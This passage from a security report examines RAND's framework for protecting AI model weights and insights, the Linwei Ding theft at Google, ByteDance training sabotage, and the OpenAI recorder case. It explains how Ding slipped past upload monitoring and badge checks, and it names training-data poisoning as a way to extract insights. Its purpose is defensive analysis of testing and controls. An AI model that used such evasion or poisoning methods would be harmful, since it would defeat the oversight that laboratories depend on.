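The count of eight may leave out military takeover, which scores 1 even for OC4 and only 2 for OC5.

RAND suspects that many companies do not have these methods in mind, because a company that expects only weaker attackers does not need to defend against them. RAND applies the same logic to its security levels, normally introducing a defence against a particular method at the lowest level whose attacker scores above 1. Defences aimed specifically at these methods therefore belong at SL4 or SL5. Under the sorting above, an ordinary penetration test covers only one of the nine methods, the locks and cameras, and only partly, so a company could commission one every year and learn almost nothing about its exposure to the other eight.

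The cut-off is less firm than it sounds, because a score of 1, which RAND calls "infeasible", can mean a chance of success of nearly 20%. RAND notes that repeated attempts raise the overall chance. Suppose that a crime syndicate has a 15% chance of getting a candidate hired into a useful position. If it tries ten times and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. Real attempts would not be fully independent, since a company with a careful hiring process would tend to stop all of them, but a laboratory at SL3 should not assume that only states can place an insider.

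### The testing RAND asks for

At SL1, RAND expects only that a laboratory's own security team look for weaknesses at least once a year. At SL2, an accredited outside company must review the system and carry out a penetration test before the laboratory considers it secure. The security team also sends staff fake phishing messages, such as emails meant to trick them into giving up a password, and trains those who fall for them. These measures are roughly what most companies mean by security testing.

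SL3 requires much more:

- The laboratory hires an elite outside team with a record of finding serious flaws, and gives it enough money to attempt complicated attacks.
- The team receives the system's design and code, an employee's credentials to test insider threats, and any further access it needs to test another part of the system.
- Testers also try to get into the buildings.
- The laboratory's own team tests continuously, with special attention to the software through which staff use the weights.

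RAND also calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, each of which should hold even if every other layer fails. Testers attack each layer separately, and the system fails the test if either one fails. They therefore cannot stop after finding the easiest route in, as a red team normally would.

For SL3, RAND recommends that employees learn to recognise when someone is approaching them, and preferably that the security team stage attacks to see whether employees report them. This comes close to testing recruitment, though RAND does not specify what kind of attack. An exercise in which a stranger makes an odd offer of consulting work would test a defence that assumed-breach tests skip, and the laboratory could learn from it without anyone accepting a bribe. A high reporting rate would still not prove much about whether employees would report an offer that looked harmless.

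At SL4, the outside team needs a proven record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services, and it also tests physical security where the weights are stored. Inside the protected area, software continually tries to copy itself and contact the internet to check that the area is isolated, and specialists try to get information out by hand. Many classified government networks run similar automated tests, and one expert told RAND that unintended connections happened on such networks about 300 times a year.

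SL4 also includes occasional integrity tests of employees. RAND acknowledges it is unclear how well these predict behaviour, though some forms deter misconduct. SL4 raises the number of independent layers to four.

SL5 has eight layers and adds a permanent team that searches for flaws nobody else has found. It contains no new test of whether staff can be bribed or threatened. RAND relies on prevention instead. Nobody may work with the system alone, and people who handle sensitive material receive bodyguards and counterintelligence support, which should make them harder to threaten. This seems sensible, because a lawful test could reveal little about how an employee would respond to a serious threat.

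Ordinary tests therefore omit much of the list because clients don't order it. A laboratory can legally give testers an employee's account, its source code, access to its buildings and six more months. With more money and wider consent, testers could also try some of the 21 omitted ways. Specialists can measure side channels on the laboratory's own machines. Employees can agree to tests of the devices they keep at home, and testers can put a harmless altered package into the laboratory's software to see whether anyone notices. Extortion and armed break-ins remain unacceptable regardless of budget, and testers can at most stage bribery.

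Irregular's web page about the study, *Securing AI Model Weights*, lists Dan Lahav as a co-author and as the head of Irregular, a red-teaming company. He therefore has a commercial interest in such orders, which is a reason to ask for independent evidence of how much an elite team finds that a cheaper one would miss.

### The later list for algorithmic insights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the nine categories and the five classes of attacker, and identified 44 ways to obtain a laboratory's know-how. Six are new: drawing insights out of someone in conversation, getting them from former employees, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, surveillance from outside the premises, surveillance from inside the premises, and poisoning training data so that a model's outputs reveal insights.

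The new list, which covers ways to steal insights, has six more entries than the old list of ways to steal weights. The four digital categories shrank from 15 entries to 10 because the researchers dropped or merged several. The four categories of unusual access, physical access, suppliers and people grew from 18 entries to 29, partly because the researchers now list some methods separately, including seduction and front companies. These four categories make up about two thirds of the new list, compared with just under half of the old one.

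The shift happens because many insights are small. A hidden microphone helps someone steal weights mainly by picking up a password or other information useful in a later step, but a single recorded conversation may be enough to steal an insight.

Weak attackers also have better chances. The experts judged that even an amateur could exploit exposed passwords, wrong settings, former employees or compromised software, or manipulate staff, because these attacks succeed mainly through the defender's mistakes. The 2024 list gave compromised third-party code a score of 1 for amateurs.

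The two sets of scores are not strictly comparable, though. For the later study, experts answered yes or no when asked whether a method was feasible, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. A high score may therefore mean that many experts thought a method was possible, not that each expert thought it was likely to succeed.

The study also defines five security levels for insights, which add to the levels for weights. A laboratory that thinks thieves are more interested in its weights can choose, for instance, level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights. The main defence is compartmentalisation, or dividing up information so that few people know all of it. Level 3 adds formal classification of information and a programme against insider threats. Levels 4 and 5 involve shielded rooms, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel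 and communication.

Restricting access to insights slows research more than restricting access to weights. A laboratory can let its staff use a model through software that never shows them the weights, but researchers cannot improve a training method without knowing what it is. Dividing that knowledge among staff also keeps colleagues from helping one another, and a laboratory may reasonably decide that the lost progress is worse than the risk of a leak.

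The theft of insights is also harder to test than the theft of weights. Testers can prove that they reached the weights by copying a decoy file. But if a tester poses as a friendly academic and gets a researcher to explain a real training method, one more outsider knows the secret, and the laboratory has to rely on a contract to protect it. The laboratory could instruct the tester to change the subject as soon as the researcher begins to answer, but it would then know only that the researcher was willing to talk, not how much a patient questioner would have learned.

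## Linwei Ding at Google: theft by an employee with authorised access

Between May 2022 and the spring of 2023, a Google software engineer named Linwei Ding copied more than 1,000 confidential files about the company's AI computers to a personal account. His job gave him permission to read the files, so he did not have to break in. Google discovered the uploads about 19 months after they began, when someone outside the company reported a talk Ding had given in Beijing.

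In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage, which means stealing them to benefit a foreign government. The judge overturned the espionage convictions in August. The theft convictions stand, though Ding is appealing.

### From the first upload to the verdict

Google hired Ding in May 2019 to work on the software that runs its data centres, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025). An indictment contains only accusations, but the jury accepted the prosecutors' case on theft. The Wire China's trial coverage gives a fuller account of what Ding was doing outside Google.

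From 2021 to early 2022, a recruiter introduced Ding to six companies in China. In May 2022 he had a video call with the chairman of one of them, a Beijing start-up called Rongshu, and on 21 May he uploaded 129 files from his work laptop. In June, Rongshu offered to make him chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. He accepted and did not tell Google. By the end of July he had uploaded nearly 600 documents.

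Ding spent the following winter in China, where he helped Rongshu look for investors. He left Rongshu in April 2023, and by the end of May he was running his own start-up, Zhisuan, which planned to sell software for linking thousands of AI chips into one supercomputer. He did not tell Google about this company either. When he applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme for start-ups, he named a Google vice-president as a referee. Prosecutors told the jury that the vice-president had never met Ding, and that Ding had set up the referee's email address himself.

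In early December 2023, while Ding was in China again, Google noticed that he had uploaded 66 files to a second personal account. Some of the files contained information about Google's staff, so investigators suspected he might be about to leave and take colleagues with him. An investigator interviewed him by video on 8 December. Ding said he wanted a record of his work and had no other job. He signed a statement that he had deleted every copy, and the investigator closed the case.

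Ding still had the earlier files. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage And Theft Of Confidential*, he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. He resigned on 26 December, so he must have downloaded them after signing the statement.

A few days later, Google heard from an outsider about Ding's presentation at a MiraclePlus event in November. It suspended his access within about an hour, searched his activity records and found the earlier uploads. FBI agents searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

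The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), dated 5 March, charged Ding with four counts of trade-secret theft and mentioned more than 500 files. In February 2025, prosecutors replaced it with an indictment on seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, one of each per category of trade secret. Ding pleaded not guilty. After an 11-day trial, the jury took about three hours to convict him on all 14 counts.

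### What the documents contained

Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents totalling about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. They identified 105 of the documents as trade secrets, and these make up the "more than two thousand pages" in the Justice Department's statements.

The pages described the AI chips Google designs, the machines that hold them, and its systems built on graphics processors bought from another company. They also covered a custom network card and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. Google uses this equipment to train and run its own models, and rents some of it to other companies.

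None of the seven categories contained model weights, so Ding's files could not have let anyone run Gemini, Google's main AI model. They are closer to algorithmic insights, but they mostly concern computers rather than training methods. A competitor could have used them to avoid some of Google's mistakes, though it would still have needed chips, engineers and a lot of money. An expert witness for the defence thought it "very implausible" that anyone could replicate even parts of the system from the 105 documents. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the documents to anyone, or that he had opened them after uploading them.

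Ding also knew a lot that wasn't in the files. In August 2022, Rongshu's chairman asked him to tell its software group about Google's internal document library. Ding replied that the documents were confidential but that knowledge was not, once a person had left the job. That may oversimplify the law, but it describes a real problem for Google, which had no way to search an engineer's memory as it could search a laptop for copied pages.

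### Which controls worked

Google already had many of the controls that a security consultant would recommend. The table compares their purpose with what happened.

| Control | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Access limited by job | Keep staff away from secrets they do not need | Ding's job covered the material |
| Monitoring of uploads | Notice confidential files leaving | Missed more than 1,000 files in 2022 and 2023, then caught 66 in December 2023 |
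| Comparison of badge and computer locations | Notice an account in use far from its owner | No alert, although Ding's laptop was in China while his badge was in California |
| Limits on network access from China | Reduce what a travelling employee can reach | Did not prevent the upload of December 2023 |
| Duty to avoid conflicting outside work | Prevent conflicts of interest | Ding concealed both companies |
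| Interview and signed statement | Find out why files had left | Ding gave false answers |
| Stored activity records | Reconstruct what an employee did | Revealed the earlier uploads once Google searched them |

The monitoring software missed the first uploads partly because of how Ding copied the documents. He pasted text and screenshots into his own notes, turned the notes into new files and uploaded those. A member of Google's security team testified that this removed details the software relied on, such as the author's identity and the folder a document came from.

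Google's software recorded six million uploads and downloads a day from company devices, which made the search harder. Over the 11 months or so of Ding's main uploads, that comes to roughly two billion events, of which his 1,255 files were fewer than one in a million. An alarm that wrongly flagged only one event in 10,000 would have produced 600 false reports a day. Adding up events by person makes the search easier, because an engineer who sends 129 files to a personal account at once stands out much more than any single file does.

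The badge system failed because Ding had asked his intern to scan his badge while he was away. She told the court that he had not said why, and that staff often scanned badges for each other after Google began requiring people to come to the office in 2023. There seems to have been no alert about mismatched locations in this case. If badge sharing was as common as she said, such an alert would mostly have caught people avoiding the office, and a security team might well have learned to ignore it.

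Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence intelligence official who follows such cases, told The Wire China that Google's work on insider threats was "horrific". That is perhaps a little harsh about the 2022 uploads, which look obvious mainly in hindsight, but it seems fairer about 8 December 2023. By then Google had confirmed that Ding had uploaded its files to a private account, and it had records of everything else he had uploaded. Investigators found his other uploads when they searched those records three weeks later. Had they searched before the interview, they could have confronted Ding with the earlier files and perhaps kept him from downloading them.

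Google itself detected only the theft of the last 66 files and depended on a tip for the others, though *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*, in The Next Web, credits it with detecting the theft. MiraclePlus had published Ding's name and biography, including his work at Google, the day after his presentation, so anyone searching the Chinese internet for Google engineers could have found them a month before the tip arrived. Running such searches on staff will annoy some of them, but a company could limit the searches to people with access to its most valuable secrets.

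### What a penetration test would have reported

An ordinary penetration test of Google's network in 2022 would probably not have revealed Ding's method, because he exploited no fault in its software or settings. Google could have repaired every serious flaw the testers found without affecting his uploads.

An assumed-breach test could have come closer to finding the gap in Google's monitoring, depending on what the testers tried. They might borrow an engineer's account and send decoy documents marked confidential to a private address. If they uploaded the original files, the monitoring software might well catch the upload, and Google would conclude that the control works. The testers would discover the gap only if they first copied the contents into new files. A tester who thinks like a hacker might not bother, since a hacker with a working account has quicker ways to remove data, but an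 employee who has been taking notes for years would do it without much thought.

Testers with an engineer's account could also have counted how many people could open each document. The indictment describes the secrets as restricted to staff whose duties related to them, while the defence argued at trial that many of Google's employees and contractors could see much of the material, as Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales de tecnología* (2026) reports. For a laboratory, the number matters whichever side was right in law, because anyone who can read a chip design can also copy it.

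The badge control would have been very easy to test. With the security director's consent, an employee going abroad could leave their badge with a colleague to scan each morning, while the director waited to see whether anyone called. The test involves no hacking, and a firm that sells penetration tests might never suggest it.

No reasonable test could cover some other parts of the case. Testers cannot find out whether a particular engineer is talking to a recruiter, and their work usually lasts weeks, while Ding spread his main uploads over almost a year. But they could have tested the investigation by staging a case in which an employee with a prepared excuse had sent a few dozen files home. This would have shown whether investigators looked for earlier transfers or accepted a signed statement.

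Ding fits RAND's OC3 category, so a laboratory at SL3 should be able to stop someone like him. In the acquittal order, the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted by Atkins (2026) in *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. At sentencing, the same judge called it a "systematic, brazen effort", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, but the first is more worrying for other companies, because it would mean that Ding took 14,000 pages without much skill or planning.

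### Theft and economic espionage

American law treats the theft of trade secrets and economic espionage as separate offences, in sections 1832 and 1831 of the federal criminal code. Both require that a person knowingly took trade secrets without permission. They differ in the intention that prosecutors must prove:

- For theft, the person must intend to turn the secret to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, knowing that this will injure the owner. The maximum sentence is 10 years for each count.
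- For economic espionage, the person must intend or know that the offence will benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent acting for one. The maximum is 15 years for each count.

Ding's lawyers argued in 2025 that the economic espionage charge should fail because no government had sponsored or coordinated what he did. The judge, Vince Chhabria, replied that section 1831 contains no such requirement, Courthouse News reported. In principle, an engineer who has never met a foreign official can commit economic espionage, so even a conviction would not have shown that an intelligence service recruited Ding.

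Most of the prosecutors' evidence of his intention dates from the last months of 2023. In November, Ding circulated a presentation that cited Chinese government policies in favour of AI. He met a state-owned company in Shanghai, which he said had offered to invest in Zhisuan. An internal memo listed government agencies and universities among the customers Zhisuan hoped to win. Around December he also applied to a talent plan in Shanghai. China's government sponsors such plans to attract researchers from abroad with salaries, funds and laboratory space. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Ding wrote in his application that his product would help bring China's computing infrastructure up to international standards.

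Ding's lawyers argued that the documents did not meet the legal definition of trade secrets, that he had copied them as notes on his own work, and that nobody had shown a connection between the notes and his company. In closing, one of them told the jury that Ding "apparently intended to do stuff that he never actually did", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). The jury rejected all of these arguments.

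The espionage charges later failed because prosecutors had told the jury that Ding stole the secrets between May 2022 and April 2023, months before his dealings with Chinese state bodies. At a hearing after the trial, prosecutors argued that he could have had the plan from the start. They also argued that the crime included his download of the files to his own computer in December 2023, when he was already seeking the state's support. Judge Chhabria objected that they had never presented the download to the jury as a theft. Ding's lawyer agreed, and said a few sentences at the trial would have solved the problem.

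On 20 August 2026, Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. In the order, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were connected to the government or that Ding meant to give the secrets to anyone in it. At most, he wrote, Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" by late 2023. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) reports that in June Chhabria had refused to overturn the theft verdict, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan.

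Some of this depends on how the prosecutors presented the case. With the same evidence and a different theory about December, another jury might have convicted Ding and the verdict might have stood. But selling services to a state-owned customer is different from stealing on a government's behalf, and many Chinese start-ups quote national policy to investors. The talent-plan application is the strongest evidence, because in it Ding offered the state something he had learned to build at Google, but it doesn't show what he was thinking 18 months earlier.

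On present findings, Ding was a self-interested insider who later looked for state customers. For Google, the difference between him and a state-directed agent is mainly legal, since it lost the same documents either way. The difference matters more to a laboratory that uses the case to plan its defences. Ding worked without the false identity, technical help or patient instruction that a foreign service could give, and the controls that would have stopped him might not stop an engineer with that support.

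### The sentence and the appeals

Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September 2026 to a day less than a year in prison. Ding must also spend two years under supervision and pay Google nearly $190,000, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). Prosecutors had asked for nearly six years in prison, and the defence for three months of home confinement. The federal guidelines suggested zero to six months, which the judge thought too lenient for such a serious theft.

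The Justice Department is appealing the espionage acquittal, according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Neither appeal appears to have been decided by early December 2026.

On 19 October, the US State Department also imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three related companies. It accused Zhisuan of taking part in or benefiting from significant theft of trade secrets, a ground for sanctions that does not require a link to the Chinese state. China's commerce ministry objected and said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets. MiraclePlus denied having invested in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google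 AI secrets case*. The indictment describes a signed agreement to exchange 7% of Zhisuan for capital, so perhaps the money never arrived.

### Sabotage by an insider: the ByteDance case

Ding copied files, but an insider can also sabotage a model's training. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, announced that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a model in a research project. It denied that its commercial products had been affected and said reports of losses in the tens of millions of dollars were exaggerated. It later sued the intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). These are ByteDance's accusations rather than court findings, and the company did not accuse the intern of working for a state.

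Google's monitoring of uploads would be useless against this kind of attack, because no file has to leave the company. A tester who reached a decoy copy of the weights would also learn little about it. A laboratory can instead require a second person to approve changes to training code, and keep records of who changed what. These defences are fairly easy to test on a small model that nobody needs. An engineer who knows about the exercise introduces a harmless fault, and the laboratory sees whether a reviewer stops it and, if not, how long the training team takes to trace it.

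## The recording device at OpenAI in 2026

On 30 September 2026, staff at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, found a small recorder behind the television in a room where its executives met. In October, US prosecutors accused an OpenAI engineer of secretly recording conversations there. Unlike Linwei Ding's uploads, which left records on Google's systems, a spoken conversation leaves no such records.

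The engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, has pleaded not guilty, and his trial should begin on 20 January 2027. Prosecutors have charged him with intercepting conversations but not with spying. No court or official has found that he acted for a foreign state.

### The allegations

Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen, joined OpenAI in July 2025, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Staff found the recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, in a USB port on the back of a television in a meeting room. OpenAI concluded that someone had put it there around 28 September. People in the room often discussed unpublished research, product plans, business deals and OpenAI's dealings with governments. Alfozan was not authorised to enter the room or attend meetings there.

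Gioino (2026), in *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*, describes an FBI agent's sworn statement in more detail. Prosecutors allege the following sequence:

- In about mid-August, Alfozan asked an internal OpenAI assistant which meeting rooms held six or more people, and where executives and outside partners usually met.
- Between 24 and 30 September, someone used a chatbot account linked to his wife to get help with building a recorder, and then a second and a third. Prosecutors have not charged his wife.
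- During September, office cameras filmed him near the executive room on ten different days. On 28 September he was there from 2:18 pm to 6:30 pm.
- On 5 October, a camera that OpenAI had installed in the room after finding the recorder filmed him looking behind the television.
- On the same day he left a bag in a printer room. Security staff searched it, found a similar recorder next to his wallet and identity card, and removed the recorder. He collected the bag the next day and sent the company a list of things he said someone had stolen, including cash and headphones. The recorder was not on the list.
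- On 9 October, the FBI arrested him and OpenAI dismissed him.

A photo caption in KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) describes the footage of 5 October as showing Alfozan planting the recorder, but by the Justice Department's dates, staff had found it five days earlier.

### How OpenAI traced the recorder

The Israeli news site ynet reports in *סערה ב-OpenAI* that OpenAI says it used its own models to work out what the device was and where it came from, and then identified the employee who had planted it. CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices* quotes a statement in which the company presented the case as an example of how AI can help against sophisticated threats.

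OpenAI sells AI, so it has an interest in crediting its models. The models may well have helped, but the published evidence consists mostly of camera footage and computer records. For instance, the chatbot account had received questions mentioning the recorder's unique hardware address, according to Hindustan Times' *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device* (2026). Investigators connected that account to Alfozan's own through shared identifiers and internet addresses. Someone who built a recorder without asking a chatbot, or who did not return to look behind the television, would have left less evidence.

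OpenAI also said in October that it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. These are the assets that laboratories guard most closely, but they do not include conversations, so the statement is consistent with the recordings that investigators later reported finding.

### The court record

Prosecutors charged Alfozan under the Wiretap Act, a federal law against using a device to intercept private speech, which carries a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The charge suits their evidence because the law also covers failed attempts, and OpenAI could not recover any files from the recorder's memory card. Prosecutors also need not prove that anyone discussed a trade secret or that a foreign government stood to benefit, questions that divided the court in Ding's case. The indictment of 27 October contains no charge of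 trade-secret theft or economic espionage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026).

Most of the public evidence about Alfozan's Saudi contacts comes from arguments over bail, where prosecutors had to show that he might flee before trial, not that he spied.

In October, prosecutors cited frequent WhatsApp messages between Alfozan and an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted him to return for a job on an AI project. In May, the family member wrote that Saudi Arabia needed Alfozan more than the US did, and he replied "100", which prosecutors took as agreement, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), which relays a report by WIRED.

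The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* reports that before his arrest, Alfozan had bought a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October. His wife and baby left the US on 10 October. Prosecutors said a member of the Saudi military had paid for tickets for them, though reports differ on whether they used those tickets or left earlier on others. Prosecutors also said that a former Twitter employee accused of helping Saudi officials had left the country before he could be charged.

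The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered in writing to pay Alfozan's bail and promised not to issue him travel documents, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*. His lawyers argued that he had lived in the US for 15 years and was applying for citizenship, with an interview due on 6 November. On 19 October, magistrate judge Alex Tse refused bail. He said the court had to weigh a $1 million guarantee against the much larger sums Alfozan might have access to. The consulate's offer may have hurt Alfozan's case by drawing attention to how much money might be available to him.

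The prosecutors' position weakened on 17 November. District Judge Vince Chhabria, who had presided over Ding's trial, set Alfozan's trial date that day and said he was worried that the defence was not getting all the evidence it should (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). He also questioned whether Alfozan should stay in jail unless the government disclosed evidence that might support a more serious charge.

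In the same week, prosecutors said they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or worked as a foreign agent, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. His lawyers then asked again for his release. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports that the lawyers' motion said prosecutors had made a slightly weaker admission, that they had "found no new evidence" for these theories. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to treat the investigation as complete.

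On 23 November, they said investigators had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer, including recordings of dozens of meetings or conversations at OpenAI during September, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). They said he appeared to have sorted the files by date, renamed them by content, transcribed some with AI and uploaded at least some to Dropbox. They also said his phone held a photograph of what looked like the confidential terms of a partnership between OpenAI and another company. At a hearing the next day, a prosecutor said that one of his devices held 540 recordings and that investigators had found evidence of trade-secret material on his computer.

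Prosecutors reported trade-secret material days after saying they knew of no evidence of trade-secret theft. The two statements are a little hard to reconcile. Part of the explanation may be legal, since having a secret on a computer does not prove the intent that the theft law requires. Prosecutors were also cautious about the recordings, writing only that many involved "what may be trade secrets".

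Tse granted Alfozan release on 24 November on a $1 million bond. Alfozan had to pay half, and three friends guaranteed the rest. He must wear an ankle monitor, obey a curfew and stay in the court's district. On 25 November, prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release, and KQED reported that a judge would hear the request on 3 December. No ruling appears to have become public by 5 December. The defence plans to ask for a later trial date.

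### National security and the judge's "no spy story"

Senior officials treated the case as a national security matter from the day the complaint became public. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the intelligence community was committed to protecting American intellectual property from foreign threats. Kash Patel, the FBI's director, called protecting this technology one of the bureau's "highest counterintelligence priorities". The US attorney whose office is prosecuting Alfozan said that defending the region's innovation was "a matter of national security".

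At the hearing in November, however, Tse said: "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now."

These statements conflict less than they seem to. None of the three officials said that Alfozan worked for Saudi Arabia, though a reader could easily have got that impression. They mainly described the importance of the technology, and Clayton also praised the president's policy on it. Tse was deciding whether a man charged only with intercepting conversations should wait for his trial in jail. He left room for other evidence with the words "right now", so his remark is not a finding that Alfozan did no spying.

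The officials also have a point whatever Alfozan's motives were. If the recordings contain what prosecutors say, a foreign service could benefit from them without having met him, for example by breaking into his Dropbox account. But the same would be true if an employee had recorded the meetings out of curiosity, so the sensitivity of the recordings is not evidence of who wanted them.

In October, prosecutors wrote that Alfozan might have wanted to improve his business prospects, help a foreign government, or both. His lawyers describe him as an overly curious tinkerer with no worse intentions, and say he has no special or covert ties to the Saudi government.

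The evidence about Saudi Arabia fits more than one of these explanations. According to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian report that relays the Financial Times, prosecutors say Alfozan repeatedly searched OpenAI's internal information for meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and with Humain, a state-backed Saudi AI company. He was also in contact with the minister, who attended a round table Alfozan hosted in San Francisco in September. Together with the hidden recorder, this looks suspicious, but someone with Alfozan's background would have ordinary reasons to know Saudi officials. He was OpenAI's only Saudi employee and had been a partner at a Riyadh venture capital firm since 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Who is Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI employee caught planting a recording device*. An investor could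 also profit from knowing which partnerships OpenAI was planning.

If prosecutors have described the files accurately, the tinkerer explanation fits the homemade device better than the recordings, which someone sorted, renamed and transcribed. The files alone do not show whether he kept them for himself, for a business or for a government. Evidence that he sent them to someone would help settle this, but the published accounts mention only his own Dropbox. For now, a laboratory that uses the case to plan its defences should treat it as one involving an alleged insider with an unknown motive.

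### Two days or three weeks

Antena 3 reports that Alfozan allegedly recorded dozens of meetings over three weeks in September and had more than 160 hours of recordings. This makes OpenAI's detection look less impressive than it did at first, when the company seemed to have found the recorder about two days after someone installed it.

A recorder left in a room for two days can capture at most 48 hours of audio. If OpenAI's installation date and the figure of 160 hours are both correct, most of the audio must come from somewhere else. The same recorder may have been in the room before, or he may have used another device. Prosecutors identified only dozens of the 540 recordings as OpenAI meetings, so some of the others may have nothing to do with the company. They do say that he was absent from many of the meetings he recorded.

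If prosecutors are right about September, someone recorded OpenAI's meetings for about three weeks before anyone noticed. Office cameras filmed Alfozan near the room throughout the month, but apparently nobody had a reason to check the footage until the recorder was found. Google had a similar problem with Ding, whose uploads were in its activity records for months before anyone searched them.

### Spoken information as a target

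A hidden recorder is hard for a company to guard against because no single team is responsible for finding it. Insider-threat teams usually monitor what employees do on company computers. Building security tries to keep strangers out, but Alfozan worked there. The IT department protects files, and a conversation does not become a file until someone records it. Prosecutors say they found these recordings on a personal computer, where software that monitors uploads from company laptops would not normally detect them.

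Spoken information is also valuable in itself. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues listed surveillance from inside the premises as one way to obtain algorithmic insights, some of which can be stated in a sentence. Executives also discuss matters that appear in no research document, such as how much they would pay for a partnership or when they expect to release a model. Recordings can also expose what visitors say. The room at OpenAI hosted government officials and business partners, and prosecutors say at least one recording captured a meeting with representatives of a foreign government.

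Eavesdroppers once had to listen to everything they recorded, which limited how much they could use. AI transcription has removed most of that work. At 150 words a minute, 160 hours of continuous talk is about 1.4 million words. That much plain text takes up less than 10 megabytes, and anyone could search it for a product name in a second.

The company also finds it hard to know what it has lost after a theft of this kind. Google could count Ding's 1,255 documents and look at each one, but OpenAI could not read the memory card of the recorder its staff found. Without the copies on Alfozan's computer, OpenAI would have had to reconstruct the conversations from calendars and people's memories.

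A background check would probably not have helped. Alfozan had studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked at Meta and been a permanent US resident since 2020, and his role at the Riyadh firm was public. A rule against hiring Saudi citizens would have excluded him, but it would also exclude Saudis who have done nothing wrong, and it would not stop an American engineer from doing the same thing.

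RAND's two highest levels of protection for insights involve shielded rooms, which stop radio signals from getting out and so would help against a device that transmits. But a recorder can also store audio until someone retrieves it, which shielding doesn't prevent. A laboratory that builds such a room also has to control who enters it and what they carry.

### Which tests could have found the recorder

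Antena 3 reports that staff found the recorder during a routine check, which could mean anything from a specialist search to a technician looking behind the screen. Companies can hire specialists to sweep for listening devices, a service the industry calls technical surveillance countermeasures. The specialists search furniture, sockets and wiring by hand, measure radio signals, and use instruments that detect electronic components even in a device that is switched off.

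The table compares a sweep with the usual scope of network and physical tests. A specialist contract could widen any of them.

| | What it usually examines | Chance of finding this recorder | What else it might have revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network test | Agreed computers, accounts and software | Low, unless the testers looked for unknown wireless devices while the recorder was transmitting | An internal assistant that tells ordinary employees where executives meet |
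| Physical test | Doors, locks, badges and reception staff | Low, because testers try to get in and do not search for what others have left | An executive room that unauthorised employees can enter |
| Technical sweep | Rooms, furniture, wiring and radio signals | High, if it took place while the recorder was there | Other hidden devices |

A network test would most likely have missed the recorder because a device in a television's USB port can draw power without connecting to the company's network. This one may have had a wireless connection, since Wi-Fi and live listening came up in the chatbot questions. If so, testers scanning for unknown wireless devices might have noticed it, but the phones and headphones in an office cause many false alarms.

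The network testers could more easily have found an earlier weakness. In an assumed-breach test with an ordinary employee's account, they might have asked the internal assistant the questions that Alfozan allegedly asked in August. If it answered, OpenAI would have learned that its software could help an employee choose a room to bug. A company could hardly block every such question, because employees need to find meeting rooms, but it could prevent the assistant from accessing executives' calendars.

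Physical testers usually start outside the building and try to get past reception, which an employee with a badge doesn't need to do. At SL4, RAND also wants specialists to test the physical security of the place where the weights are stored, which is unlikely to be near an executive meeting room. A laboratory could pass that test while leaving the meeting room open to anyone on the same floor.

Of the three, only a sweep is meant to find such a device. The search by hand would probably have mattered most here, because a recorder that does not transmit is hard to find by its radio signals, and an instrument that detects electronics would react to the television anyway. Someone looking behind the screen would have seen a lump of toilet paper in a USB port.

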